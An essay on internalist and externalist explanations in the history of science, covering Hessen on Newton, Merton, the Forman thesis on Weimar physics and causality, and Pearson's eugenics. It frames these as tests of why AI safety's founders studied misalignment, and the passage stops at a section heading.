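# Why AI safety studies what it studies: explanations from ideas and explanations from social context

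## Internalist and externalist explanations of science

AI safety research aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its founders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, began writing about the subject around 2000. They wrote mostly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its designers or users did not intend. They gave far less attention to power concentration, in which a small group of people uses AI to gain unchecked power over everyone else. One possible explanation for this difference is the theory they used. They reasoned a great deal about rational agents, which are idealised decision makers that pick the action with the highest expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of its outcomes). Someone who thinks in those terms will more readily consider a machine with the wrong goals than a coup. Another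 possible explanation is that the founders' class, sex, race, occupation, wealth or circle of friends determined which dangers seemed real to them.

Historians of science have debated internalist and externalist explanations since the 1930s. An internalist explanation attributes a scientific development to ideas, arguments, methods and evidence within the field, while an externalist explanation attributes it to social, economic, political or cultural circumstances. The historian J. A. Schuster, in the textbook chapter *Old and Outdated Tales of the History of Science I*, points out that both camps pictured science as having a purely intellectual inside and an outside containing everything else. They disagreed about whether the outside shaped the inside. Internalists usually held that bad surroundings could hold science back, as when a church silences an astronomer, but could not give it its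 direction.

### Hessen, Merton and Koyré

The classic statement of the externalist case is *The Social and Economic Roots of Newton's Principia*, which the Soviet physicist Boris Hessen presented to an international congress of historians of science in London in 1931. Hessen objected to crediting Newton's work to genius. As a Marxist, he tried to explain both the content and the direction of that work by how people of the time produced and traded goods.

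Hessen began with the growth of trade, asked what practical problems it raised, and then asked what physics was needed to solve them. Merchants wanted ships that carried more cargo, and calculating a ship's capacity requires knowing how much water the hull displaces, which is a problem in hydrostatics. Captains out of sight of land wanted to know their longitude. Before reliable chronometers, they could find it by measuring the distance between the Moon and the fixed stars, but only with an exact theory of the Moon's motion. Canal builders had to calculate water pressure, and mine owners needed better pumps and ventilation as their shafts went deeper. War increased the demand for metal. Cromwell required 335 cannon in March and April 1652 and another 1,500 guns in December. The physics needed for these problems covers much of seventeenth-century mechanics, and Hessen took this overlap as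 evidence that economic needs had determined which problems physicists studied.

The match between the topics of mechanics and the needs of merchants is weaker evidence than it looks. Mechanics applies to anything that moves, floats or falls, so nearly every topic in it has some use in shipping, mining or war. A historian would find the same match whether or not those needs had moved anyone to study the subject. The *Principia* also fits the argument poorly because, as Schuster notes in *Old and Outdated Tales of the History of Science II*, it deals with the general laws of motion and the planets rather than practical problems such as draining mines. J. D. Bernal, a British scientist who followed Hessen's lead, saw that the great discoveries of the period did not look like answers to technical problems. He replied that the real product of early capitalism was the scientific method, which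 benefited technology only from the late eighteenth century. That reply is a large concession, because it gives up the direct link between the problems of trade and the problems Newton worked on. Schuster concludes that Hessen is easy to rebut on Newton but much harder to rebut on the general claim that economic change affected the sciences.

Robert Merton, an American sociologist, attempted something more modest in his 1938 study of seventeenth-century England. Steven Shapin, a historian and sociologist of science, reread the study in *Understanding the Merton Thesis* (1988) and found it far more cautious than its critics had supposed. Merton wanted to explain why science gained followers and prestige in England, and why scientists' attention moved from some subjects to others. He traced the rise in prestige largely to Puritanism, by which he meant the feelings beneath Puritan doctrines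 more than the doctrines themselves. One such feeling was the conviction that useful work in the world glorified God. He explained the shifts in attention by economic and military needs, borrowing freely from Hessen's findings while rejecting his Marxism.

Merton did not try to explain what scientists discovered or the method they used. "Specific discoveries and inventions belong to the internal history of science," he wrote. He conceded that even their choice of subjects might have been much the same without outside pressure, because many of the problems followed directly from earlier science. The same doubt applies to any social explanation of why AI safety took up misalignment.

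Schuster (2020), in *Robert Merton's Sociology of Science*, uses the chemist Robert Boyle to illustrate a different difficulty. Boyle began as an alchemist in the tradition of Jan Baptist van Helmont and turned in the 1650s to the mechanical philosophy, which explains nature by matter in motion. Some form of Puritanism fits each position, so Puritanism cannot explain why or when Boyle moved from one to the other. The traits Merton attributed to Puritans were also common to Protestants in general, and Catholic Europe contributed at least as much to the science of the period. Merton had partly anticipated this last point. He acknowledged that science had flourished in Catholic Italy, and he later denied that Puritanism had been indispensable.

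Alexandre Koyré, a Russian émigré and the most celebrated internalist, disagreed with both Hessen and Merton. He held that nobody simply collects facts and generalises from them, since what people take to be a fact depends on the concepts they bring to it. On his account, modern science began when Copernicus, Galileo, Kepler and Newton adopted a new metaphysics, the belief that nature is fundamentally mathematical. Aristotle's followers had reached different conclusions because they started from different assumptions, not because they were stupid. Two other internalists, A. C. Crombie and John Herman Randall, thought the key was method, which scholars had been refining slowly since Aristotle. Koyré did not explain why a handful of people changed their metaphysics in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and not earlier or later. He declined to look for a cause in society, so his history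 gives the change no cause outside the ideas themselves.

### Lakatos's rule and Bloor's tenets

In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1970), the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a rule for what internal and external history should each explain. The historian starts from a methodology, meaning a theory of what counts as good scientific reasoning, and uses it to work out how a science would have developed if scientists had reasoned well. Lakatos called this a rational reconstruction, and it is what he meant by internal history. The historian then compares it with what happened. Good reasoning explains what scientists did where the two match, and external history, which draws on psychology and sociology, explains only the departures.

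Lakatos saw that the line between internal and external explanations depends on the historian's methodology. For some sixty years, Newton's followers kept his law of gravity even though their calculation from it gave only about half of the observed turning of the Moon's orbit. In 1749 Alexis Clairaut showed that the calculation was wrong, not the law. A historian who thinks scientists should drop a theory once a prediction fails must find a social cause for their loyalty, such as Newton's prestige. Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably protect the core of a productive theory from awkward results, and a historian who agrees with him needs no social cause to explain it. Similarly, someone who thinks misalignment was the right problem to study in 2000 will explain the choice of AI safety's founders as rational, while someone who thinks it was the wrong problem will look for a social cause.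 Each explanation assumes a judgment about whether the founders chose well, so it cannot be used as evidence for that judgment.

David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, rejected this whole arrangement in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). He and his colleague Barry Barnes led what became known as the strong programme, the proposal to explain true and false beliefs alike by the same kinds of cause, social ones included. Bloor gave it four tenets:

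- Causality: the sociologist looks for the conditions, social and otherwise, that bring beliefs about.
- Impartiality: true beliefs need explaining as much as false ones, and successes as much as failures.
- Symmetry: the same kinds of cause must serve for both.
- Reflexivity: sociologists must be ready to explain their own theories in the same way.

Symmetry is the tenet that people dispute. Suppose a historian writes that supporters of phrenology, the practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, believed in it because it suited the ambitions of their class, while its opponents rejected it because the anatomical evidence contradicted it. Bloor would reject this account because it explains one side by interests and the other by evidence, based on knowing which side turned out to be right. A symmetrical account would cover the interests and evidence at work on both sides. It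 would not have to conclude that phrenology was as good as anatomy. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, stresses that using the same methods to explain why people found two beliefs credible does not mean calling the beliefs equally true.

In arguments about AI safety, a critic breaks the tenet by attributing the fear of misaligned machines to the founders' wealth while attributing their own fear of tech billionaires to plain observation. A safety researcher also breaks it by explaining the field's agenda through arguments but its critics' views through politics.

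Historians have applied reflexivity to both externalists and internalists. In *The Socio-political Roots of Boris Hessen*, the historian Loren Graham explains Hessen's paper on Newton by its social context, as Hessen had explained Newton's work. In the months before the London congress, Hessen had been defending Einstein's theory of relativity against crude Marxist attacks in the Soviet Union, and he was under political pressure himself. Graham argues that Hessen wrote the Newton paper to help that defence and to improve his own standing. Schuster holds that the internalists were united by a wish not to surrender the history of science to Marxists. Neither account shows that Hessen or the internalists were wrong. Whether a belief's origin counts against it is a separate question, and Hessen could have had political reasons to look for an argument and still have found a good one.

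### What an explanation of science can be about

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three things a historian may want to explain: problem choice (which questions researchers take up), the content of the theories they arrive at, and other researchers' acceptance of those theories. A social explanation has to prove much more for some of these than for others. The Moon example will also illustrate this difference.

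The need for better navigation could largely explain why so many able people worked on the Moon's motion. Accepting this explanation requires only that there were more good questions than people to work on them, and that something besides evidence helped decide which questions came first. Hardly anyone would deny that. The explanation also doesn't cast doubt on the astronomers' results, since a navy can pay for a calculation without influencing its result.

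The needs of navigation don't explain why gravity in Newton's theory weakens with the square of the distance rather than the cube, since a shipowner wants accurate tables and has no stake in the exponent. An externalist about content has to show that people in a different society, with the same question and the same observations, would have arrived at a different law. This is hard to show because the social cause has to compete with the evidence, which already offers an explanation of the law's form.

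An externalist about acceptance has to show that patronage, religion or national loyalty, and not the evidence available at the time, determined whether other astronomers accepted a theory. This is easier in a young science with poor data than in a mature one. In *Science and Society* (2005), a study of Shapin's work, Alexander Dalziel makes the related point that theories about the ultimate nature of matter may depend more on the social structure of the scientific community than the claims of observational astronomy do.

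Scholars have accepted social explanations of scientists' choice of topics more readily than social explanations of the content of science. Shapin recalls that around 1970 almost all scholars thought sociology could explain scientific errors and institutions, and perhaps the choice of topics, but not genuine scientific knowledge. In 1988 he wrote that no historian seriously denied that social and economic considerations affected which topics scientists chose. Scholars still disagree about content. The sociologist Stephen Cole complained in 1992 that followers of the new sociology had not produced one case study in which social processes changed the specific content of a science. Shapin disagrees and points to a large body of historical work. The best-known candidate for such a case is Paul Forman's 1971 claim that a hostile culture led German physicists to embrace a physics without causality.

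Because the question about AI safety's founders is why they chose the problem they did, a social answer is easier to believe than anything Hessen needed to show about Newton. It is also less damaging, since the founders' arguments about misalignment could still be sound even if their surroundings led them to study it.

The founders, however, chose to work on misalignment because they thought misaligned AI was a likely catastrophe and a worse one than its rivals, rather than simply because it was an attractive puzzle. They also offered arguments for this belief. An externalist can say that the founders' surroundings made the problem interesting to them, or gave them the skills to work on it, and so explain only their choice of problem. But if the externalist says that their surroundings made them believe in the danger, this is a claim about why they accepted an idea, and the externalist has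 to address their arguments for it as well.

### Shapin's diagnosis

By the 1990s many historians had grown tired of the dispute, and Shapin wrote its history in *Discipline and Bounding* (1992). On Dalziel's reading, Shapin treated it as a series of attempts to draw boundaries, with each side enlarging or shrinking the part of science in which society could matter. The terms also favoured the internalists from the start. A history of science can consist entirely of equations and experiments, but if it covers only the scientists' churches, incomes and politics, it is no longer a history of science. Pure externalism therefore cannot exist, in Shapin's phrase, "without historical contradiction".

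Shapin proposed dropping the boundary. He argued that scientists form a society of their own, with ranks, rules and shared habits, so society is already inside science. He also argued that historians should describe past scientists in the terms those scientists used. A seventeenth-century natural philosopher who saw the study of nature as a way of glorifying God did not treat religion as an outside influence. Dalziel thinks Shapin pushed this too far. Historians of science, rather than historians of politics, study Newton because his greatest work was in mathematics and natural philosophy, and an account of that work has to deal with what he was trying to find out.

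Critics also complain that the dispute had hardly any externalists. Textbooks present Merton as one, but he refused to explain any discovery by social causes. Shapin finds it plausible that the talk of "internal" and "external" factors began with Merton and his circle, who used it to keep sociology away from scientific ideas. Many other historians combined both approaches, and some later writers suspect that the sociologists of the 1970s divided them into opposing sides after the fact. Hessen comes closest to being an externalist, but even he spent much of his paper on hydrostatics and the theory of the Moon.

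Schuster (2020) writes in *Beyond Internalism and Externalism* that most historians came to treat each science as a small subculture within the larger society, in which experts compete to get their claims accepted. Schuster compares this to a university, which nobody who has worked in one would explain entirely by its own inner logic or entirely by the wishes of a government minister. Historians therefore have to research in each case how much outside influence there was and where it came from. The source might be religion in the seventeenth century, industry in the nineteenth and the state in the late twentieth.

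Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) prepared the way for this view, but Kuhn himself gave outside factors a smaller role. As Schuster reads him, he thought they influenced science only during upheavals, when scientists had lost confidence in the shared framework that normally determines which puzzles they work on. If Kuhn was right, a field in its founding years should be unusually open to outside influence, because nobody has yet settled what its puzzles are. AI safety was such a field in 2000, but for the same reason it was also open to whatever theory its founders brought with them.

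### Two hypotheses about AI safety

The historians' dispute gives two hypotheses to test about AI safety. The formal-lineage explanation is that the founders chose to study misalignment because they worked with the theory of rational agents. The social-position explanation is that they chose it because of their class, sex, race, occupation, wealth or social circle.

The formal-lineage explanation is internalist and the social-position explanation is externalist, though the distinction is not exact. A circle of friends who argue about ideas every day is a social fact about the founders, but on Schuster's view it is also internal to their science. The two explanations can both be partly true, but they have different implications for people other than the founders. If the formal-lineage explanation is right, people from quite different backgrounds who took up the same mathematics should also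 have arrived at the problem of misalignment. If the social-position explanation is right, people much like the founders should have arrived at it even if they used a different theory.

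## German physicists and causality after the First World War

In *Weimar Culture, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (1971), the American historian of physics Paul Forman argued that German physicists turned against the principle of causality because educated Germans had come to despise it after losing the First World War. He restated this argument, known as the Forman thesis, in *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity* (2022), where he wrote that the public mood had made physicists "ardently hope for, actively search for, and willingly embrace" a quantum mechanics without causality.

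By "causality", physicists of the time mostly meant what philosophers call determinism, the principle that earlier conditions and exact laws fix every event. Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and particles that physicists worked out between 1925 and 1928, seemed to violate this principle. For example, the theory gives the probability that a radioactive atom will decay in the next hour, but not when it will decay. The physicists Forman wrote about gave up determinism. In *Mecánica cuántica acausal socialmente determinada*, Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero (2008) criticise him for using "causality" and "determinism" as synonyms, since biological evolution has causes but no fixed outcome.

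### Forman's argument

Forman begins with Germany's defeat in 1918. The country lost its empire and its military power, and inflation later destroyed the savings of the middle class, including professors. Many educated Germans blamed the disaster on the pre-war faith in technology and reason, and turned to *Lebensphilosophie*, or "philosophy of life", which valued intuition and lived experience above analysis. Many physicists read its most popular book, Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922). Spengler linked causality with numbers, dissection and death, and contrasted it with destiny and life. Alexei Kojevnikov's *Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022) quotes Forman's observation that this philosophy had two characteristic words, *Anschaulichkeit* (the quality of being easy to visualise or grasp intuitively) as a word of praise and *Kausalität* (causality) as a term of abuse.

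Physicists had more reason to fear for their prestige than for their income. Their laboratories were still the best equipped in Europe, their salaries kept up with inflation well enough to live on, and an emergency fund replaced some of the lost research money. But they had supported the war eagerly, and the public had hoped science would win it and was now sceptical or hostile.

Forman's main evidence for how German physicists reacted comes from public addresses. German professors often spoke to audiences drawn from all the faculties, and had to explain in general terms what their subject was for. Before and during the war, physicists had justified their work by its usefulness to industry and the army. Now they described it as a creative activity, almost an art. Einstein and Max Born, among others, adopted the fashionable talk of a "crisis" in science. Richard von Mises, an applied mathematician,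 came much closer to Spengler's views. In passages added to a 1921 address, he wrote that a Western culture built on knowledge and achievement would probably decline over the next few centuries, though there was still room for generations of work.

So far the argument concerns only how physicists talked about science. The controversial step is from there to what they said about nature. Between 1919 and 1925 a number of physicists, joined by a mathematician and a philosopher, publicly abandoned strict causality or restricted it. Gregor Schiemann (1996), in *Wer beeinflußte wen?* ("Who influenced whom?"), lists nine of them by date of first publication:

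| Year | Author | Publication, with its title in English |
|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Franz Exner | Lectures on the Physical Foundations of the Natural Sciences |
| 1920 | Hermann Weyl | The Relation of the Causal to the Statistical Approach in Physics |
| 1921 | Walter Schottky | The Causality Problem of Quantum Theory as a Basic Question of Modern Science |
| 1922 | Walther Nernst | On the Range of Validity of the Laws of Nature |
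| 1922 | Richard von Mises | On the Present Crisis of Mechanics |
| 1922 | Erwin Schrödinger | What Is a Law of Nature? |
| 1924 | Albrecht Senftleben | On the Foundations of Quantum Theory |
| 1924 | Niels Bohr, with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater | The Quantum Theory of Radiation |
| 1925 | Hans Reichenbach | The Causal Structure of the World and the Difference between Past and Future |

Exner, a physicist in Vienna, argued that nobody can tell from a single event whether it happened by chance. Scientists derive laws from large numbers of events, and the laws hold for the average. Causality can therefore hold for everything large enough to see without holding for atoms. Nernst defended the same view in an address as rector of the University of Berlin. He conceded that the strict principle of causality had perhaps squeezed the mind like "Spanish boots", an instrument of torture, and said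 scientists now had a duty to loosen it so that philosophy could move freely. In a note he added that physics and theology would then show a striking and unexpected parallel.

Forman concluded that the movement against causality was mainly an attempt by German physicists to adapt their science, including its content, to the values around them. He also thought the result was fortunate. The physicists gave up causality to improve their public image, and this turned out to be what the unsolved problems of atomic physics required.

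### Why the dates matter

Werner Heisenberg, one of the creators of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1927 that the theory had definitively refuted the law of causality. But the theory cannot fully explain why physicists abandoned causality, because some had doubted it before the theory appeared in 1925. Exner published his doubts in 1919, and Schrödinger published his in 1922. Forman inferred that social pressure had been the main cause and that problems in atomic physics had played only a secondary part. The timing also suggests that Germany's defeat in 1918 played a role. Schiemann agrees with Forman that criticism of causality became conspicuous in physics only from 1919. Earlier critics were fewer, and most of them had not doubted that laws govern the smallest processes.

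The argument from dates rules out quantum mechanics as the physicists' reason for doubting causality, but not other reasons from physics, and Schiemann shows that they had some. Since the nineteenth century, physicists had explained heat by statistical assumptions about huge numbers of molecules. Max Planck's first quantum theory, in 1900, was also statistical, and physicists could calculate radioactive decay only with probabilities. All nine authors appealed to results of this kind. Schiemann thinks Forman's most serious mistake was to suppose that these results gave insufficient grounds for doubting causality.

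But most of these results were years old by 1919, so they cannot explain why the doubts arose when they did. Schiemann concludes that physics explains the content of the criticism but not its timing, and that the hostile culture probably triggered doubts that physicists already had reason to hold.

Physics may also explain part of the timing. Around 1920, Bohr's 1913 model of the atom did not give an adequate basis for calculating experimental results, so atomic theory was in crisis at the same time as German society. These two suspected causes are confounded, meaning that nobody can separate their effects by looking only at people exposed to both. A similar question about timing in AI safety is whether its founders learned the theory of rational agents before or after they began to worry about misaligned machines.

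### Speeches and private letters

John Hendry, who wrote the first major critique of the thesis in 1980, objected to Forman's reliance on speeches. Speeches are good evidence of what a speaker wanted an audience to hear, but Hendry argued that historians must look at physicists' technical work and private correspondence to find out whether the content of physics had changed. He also argued that only a few physicists had rejected causality, mostly for reasons internal to physics.

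Schiemann's account contains a partial answer on the speeches. A physicist who adapted his views to public opinion would have convinced nobody unless he presented the change as a result of research, so open admissions should be rare. That is plausible, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because Forman's defenders could count both an admission and its absence as evidence for it.

Kojevnikov points out that Forman discussed the physicists who defended causality, such as Einstein and Planck, and openly sympathised with them. This answers the charge that Forman ignored them, but it does less to support his stronger claim that the intellectual environment had "virtually dictated" how physicists rebuilt their science. Einstein and Planck lived in the same environment as the physicists who gave up causality and were at least as prominent.

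Kojevnikov has also examined letters of the kind Hendry asked for. In June 1919 the physicist Paul Ehrenfest wrote to Bohr that "an uncannily intensive reaction against rationalism" was building up even among people in technology and industry. He expected that professors with a rationalist upbringing would soon face "mystical" students, and that warmer and less clear-headed teachers would gain the most influence. Around the same time Bohr drafted a letter, which he probably never sent, saying he was inclined to take the most radical or even mystical views of how light and matter interact.

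Kojevnikov thinks Ehrenfest's letter almost literally confirms Forman's main claim. The letter shows that a leading physicist remarked on the mood in private and expected it to affect teaching. But Ehrenfest kept his rationalist convictions. He was also writing from the Netherlands to Denmark, and both countries had stayed neutral in the war. If the mood was as strong in those countries, either it spread from Germany or defeat was not its only cause.

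Other letters show physicists changing sides. In 1924 Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. Schrödinger welcomed the idea, but Wolfgang Pauli called it a "reactionary Copenhagen Putsch". After experiments refuted the proposal, Pauli wrote to Bohr that probability had no place in the fundamental laws of a satisfactory theory. He changed his mind in 1926, when he showed that Schrödinger's wave function could give the probability of an electron's position. Schrödinger moved in the opposite direction, telling the physicist Wilhelm Wien in August 1926 that he no longer liked the idea of absolute chance, which he had "championed so enthusiastically four years ago". By then he had created wave mechanics, which he hoped would let physicists visualise the atom.

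In both cases the physicist changed his mind after his own latest result. Kojevnikov calls the reversals opportunistic and concludes that Weimar culture left physicists some choice. Schrödinger could please the public by rejecting causality or by offering *Anschaulichkeit*, and he did each at different times. The culture therefore cannot explain why he switched from one to the other, just as Puritanism could not explain why Boyle took up the mechanical philosophy when he did.

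### The same theory in other countries

In a later paper Forman compared the reception of quantum mechanics in Germany and Britain. He was attempting a matched comparison, which looks at groups that share one suspected cause but differ in the other. Physicists in both countries had the same equations, but hostility to science was much weaker in Britain. Forman found that British physicists were much less committed to the view that the theory had abolished causality. Physicists in the United States were largely indifferent to the question.

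The comparison is better evidence than a list of German converts, because physicists in both countries used the same equations, so the equations cannot explain why their views differed. But Germany and Britain differed in more than their attitude to science. German-speaking physicists had created much of quantum mechanics, and they had a tradition of philosophical addresses in which to interpret it. The comparison also begins after the theory existed, so it can help explain why physicists interpreted quantum mechanics as they did, but not why Exner or Weyl doubted causality before 1925.

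Kojevnikov contrasts Germany with the Soviet Union, where educated people admired science and causality was beyond question in official Marxism. By the end of 1927 Bohr was stressing limits on causality, the individuality of atomic processes, and a restricted kind of *Anschaulichkeit* (visualisability). Abram Joffe, the leading organiser of Soviet physics, said nearly the opposite at a political gathering in honour of a book by Lenin: quantum mechanics was impossible to visualise, it was statistical but still causal, and its particles had lost their individuality. The loss of individuality suited Soviet ideology, in which the collective ranked above the individual.

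Joffe's talk was also a public address to an audience he needed to please, so Hendry's objection applies to it too. Kojevnikov answers with an example from technical physics. Around the same time, Soviet theorists were modelling solids and liquids in terms of "collective excitations", and Kojevnikov argues that socialist ideas about collectivism helped shape their concepts and mathematics.

In another paper, Forman showed that German physicists' interpretations of quantum mechanics fitted the theory only loosely. They called a highly abstract formalism *anschaulich* (visualizable), and they spoke of the "indestructible individuality" of particles that are indistinguishable in the theory. He concluded that quantum mechanics had little connection to the philosophy that physicists attached to it. This claim is narrower than his 1971 claim that they had adapted the content of their science. It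 concerns what physicists said about their theory, which a culture can influence more easily than it can influence equations.

The narrower claim also helps answer an objection from Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero, who say that Forman never examined the internal development of atomic physics. They argue that if outside pressure made physicists reject determinism, then physics left to itself could have produced a deterministic theory, and Forman had to show how. But they also mention that David Bohm published a deterministic version of quantum mechanics in 1952, so such a theory was possible. Schiemann adds that physicists had proposed causal theories of the atom in the 1920s. These theories had lost out by shortly after 1928, and he thinks physics alone cannot explain why.

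### How culture could reach a theory

Other critics asked how a public mood could influence physics. The conference abstract *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics* summarises a 1984 analysis by P. Kraft and P. Kroes, who complained that Forman described physicists as reacting to outside pressure almost by reflex. They also accused him of hindsight for assuming that work on quanta raised the question of causality, when physicists generally connected the two only after 1927. Before that, the main puzzle was how energy could come in separate packets when classical physics treated it as continuous.

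The charge of hindsight is fair for most physicists, but some had made the connection early, as the title of Schottky's 1921 article shows. On the charge about reflexes, Forman called his approach sociological rather than psychological and said he did not need to know whether the physicists were sincere. This keeps the argument simple, but it leaves out the steps by which public hostility would have influenced a scientific theory.

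Hans Radder had already objected in 1983 that Forman described no clear mechanism. He studied Kramers, Bohr's co-author, and argued that social pressure affected Kramers's physics only through Kramers's views about what knowledge is. Radder regarded Bohr and Kramers's 1924 theory as the only important acausal theory of the period. The theory is an awkward example for Forman because, according to the conference abstract, even supporters such as Schrödinger and Born favoured it for reasons other than external pressure, and experiments refuted it.

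Forman also has to explain why physicists would give in to a hostile public. He had once expected scientists under attack to close ranks and reaffirm their traditional values, but he changed his mind after watching American scientists accommodate their critics around 1970. Schiemann thinks this analogy is too weak. In his view, generous funding and close ties with colleagues abroad should have made it easier for German physicists to ignore public opinion. He also thinks Forman exaggerated the hostility. Some movements in Weimar culture welcomed technology or science, such as the Bauhaus school of design and the Vienna Circle of philosophers, and Forman treated them as exceptions.

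The historian Norton Wise made a different criticism, that Forman's account was not social enough. Forman described physicists as a separate group who surrendered to a culture outside them, although they belonged to the educated public, read the same books and shared many of its feelings. Wise proposed a model in which "resources and participation replace influences and capitulation", where scientists use the images and ideas from their culture that help them. The Soviet models of solids fit this description well.

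Wise's picture is more realistic, but it predicts less. Evidence could contradict Forman's claim that public hostility would make physicists give up causality. But if a culture only supplies resources, almost any outcome is compatible with it, and historians have to show in each case that a scientist took an idea from the culture and would not have found it in physics.

### Vienna indeterminism

The most developed alternative to the Forman thesis is a history of ideas. In *Vienna indeterminism*, Michael Stöltzner (1999) traces the rejection of determinism to the physicists Ernst Mach, Ludwig Boltzmann and Exner. In his account of physics in the 1920s, as in the formal-lineage explanation of AI safety, people reached a conclusion because of the theory they had inherited.

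Mach contributed a weaker definition of causality. Planck and most other German physicists followed the philosopher Immanuel Kant and held that science has to presuppose causality, and that strict laws had to underlie any statistical theory. For Mach, causality meant only that some quantities depend on others in a regular way, as the volume of a gas depends on its pressure. A physicist who accepts this definition can look for regular relations without first assuming that every individual event has a determining cause.

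The second law of thermodynamics implies that heat flows from hot bodies to cold ones. Boltzmann argued that this is overwhelmingly probable but not certain, because the molecules could by chance move so that heat flows the other way. In 1898 he suggested that even the laws of motion for molecules might hold only on average.

Exner proposed that all apparently strict laws might arise in this way. Coin tossing shows why this is possible. In 100 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, which is 5 per cent of the tosses. In a million tosses, the typical difference is about 500, which is only 0.05 per cent. The typical departure from the average, as a share of the total, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events. Any visible object contains so many molecules that the departures are usually too small to notice, so even if the molecules behaved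 purely by chance, the object would appear to follow an exact law.

Exner and his successors combined this idea with the frequency interpretation of probability, which defines an event's probability as how often it occurs in a long series. *Vienna Indeterminism II* (2002) explains that this allowed them to treat large collections of events as basic facts of nature, without needing hidden causes behind each event. They held that determinists had to produce the evidence, but they did not claim to have proved determinism false.

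*Causality, realism and the two strands of Boltzmann's legacy* (Stöltzner, 2003) places Exner, Schrödinger and von Mises in this tradition. Schiemann notes that Exner had developed Nernst's view before Nernst did. Four of the nine authors in the table therefore have a link to Vienna. Schiemann also considers Exner the critic of causality least likely to have been influenced by *Lebensphilosophie*.

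Stöltzner also disagrees with Forman's reading of the public addresses as a response to post-war hostility. He argues that German-speaking physicists had a long tradition of philosophical speeches and popular essays, with Mach and Hermann von Helmholtz as their models. After 1913 they increasingly held such discussions in the journal *Die Naturwissenschaften*, where Schottky, Nernst and von Mises published their articles on causality. If he is right, the physicists' public discussion of philosophy after the war is not in itself a sign of pressure, and Forman would need to show that what they said had changed since before the war.

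The line from Mach and Boltzmann to Exner is less direct than this outline suggests. In *Was physics ever deterministic?*, Marij van Strien (2021) shows that neither Mach nor Boltzmann gave up determinism as a rule for doing science. Boltzmann said in an 1899 lecture that science is possible only if circumstances uniquely determine what happens. Mach wrote in 1905 that nobody could prove determinism or indeterminism, but that every thinker is necessarily a determinist while doing research. Exner's conclusion built on their ideas, but neither of them reached it. Van Strien also finds that physicists had come to regard determinism as a working assumption more than an established fact about nature, so those who saw it that way had less to give up than Forman's account implies.

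The lineage also doesn't explain the timing very well. Boltzmann's suggestion was more than twenty years old when the cluster of physicists began to renounce causality. Stöltzner's list of Viennese indeterminists also doesn't include Weyl, Schottky, Senftleben, Bohr or Reichenbach. Schiemann's division fits these facts better than either explanation alone, because on his account the arguments could come from physics while the post-war mood made them attractive to so many people at once.

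Forman rejected the Viennese account. In a statement for a 2021–22 fellowship at the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine, *An Empirico-Critical Examination of "Vienna Indeterminism"*, he described it as an effort to restore the intellectual independence of the physical sciences. He planned to test it against the evidence and complained that historians no longer welcome such tests where ideology, patriotism or careers are at stake. Forman gives no evidence there that Stöltzner is wrong about Mach, Boltzmann or Exner. He mostly explains why people might want to believe Stöltzner, and his own account could be explained in the same way. He wrote his thesis during the Vietnam War, when many younger Americans distrusted physicists as makers of weapons, and he compared Weimar scientists with the American scientists around him. Like Hessen's political reasons for writing about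 Newton, these motives do not show which account is true.

The philosopher Ernst Cassirer's case shows that a thinker could reach the main Viennese tenets from a rival tradition. *Parallel Convergences* (Giovanelli 2025) examines his 1936 book on determinism. Cassirer, whose background was Kantian, accepted the main Viennese tenets, including the fundamental status of statistical laws and the frequency interpretation of probability. He used them to argue that quantum mechanics had undermined the idea of particles as individual substances, whereas the Viennese thought it had done away with causality. The case is weak evidence about the years before 1925, because by 1936 Cassirer could reason from quantum mechanics itself.

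### Which evidence persuaded historians

Even Forman's critics accepted some of what he argued from physicists' speeches. Hendry agreed that physicists knew about the values of Weimar culture, that this culture was markedly hostile to causality, and even that it had influenced their attitudes in some weak sense. Cala Vitery and Pohl Valero report general agreement that physicists changed how they justified their work to the public, a claim for which speeches are direct evidence. But the speeches did not convince Hendry or many others that public hostility changed the content of physics.

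Evidence about dates had more effect on the debate over Forman's argument. Schiemann rejects much of the argument but still concludes that something outside physics helped determine when doubts about causality appeared. Pre-war sources have counted against Forman because they show that some of the ideas were older than Germany's defeat. Forman acknowledged in his fellowship statement that historians and philosophers of physics were increasingly citing Vienna indeterminism with approval.

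Historians have accepted Forman's general claim, that local culture influences science, more readily than his explanation of the Weimar case. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011), in *The Forman Thesis*, write that this influence now hardly seems to need proof, because historians have described so many other examples. Forman nevertheless says that few historians, and even fewer philosophers, have affirmed his thesis. Studies of other sciences can make it more plausible that culture affected German physics, but they cannot show why Weyl or Schottky gave up causality.

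## Karl Pearson's statistics and the eugenics movement

Forman's critics complained that he never explained how a public mood could influence a physicist's theory. The history of statistics suggests a more definite mechanism, because a political movement had a use for a particular formula. Karl Pearson (1857–1936), who built much of modern statistics at University College London, supported eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by encouraging supposedly superior people to have more children and others to have fewer. Historians disagree about whether his eugenics shaped his mathematics. As in the dispute about AI safety, the question is whether technical needs or the founders' class and politics shaped the field.

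Donald MacKenzie, an Edinburgh sociologist who followed the strong programme, made the main case for a political explanation. His *Development of statistical theory in Britain, 1865-1925* (1978) traced close connections between statistics and eugenics in the work of Pearson and of Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who introduced the idea of correlation. He suggested that opposed social interests had generated and sustained two of Pearson's controversies, one with the early followers of Gregor Mendel and one with the statistician George Udny Yule. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, in his review *Hereditary Genius*, quotes the claim in MacKenzie's 1981 book, *Statistics in Britain 1865–1930*, about Galton, Pearson and the younger statistician R. A. Fisher that eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content".

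MacKenzie argued that eugenics favoured professional people because it ranked people by inherited ability, and professionals owed their position to education and ability more than to land or capital. Supporters of eugenics needed to show that ability and character run in families, which required a measure of how closely relatives resemble each other. MacKenzie held that this need influenced which measure Pearson designed. This is an interest explanation, which traces a scientific judgment to the goals of the scientist's social group. MacKenzie's evidence for the influence of eugenics on the measure comes from Pearson's quarrel with Yule.

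### Three measures of association

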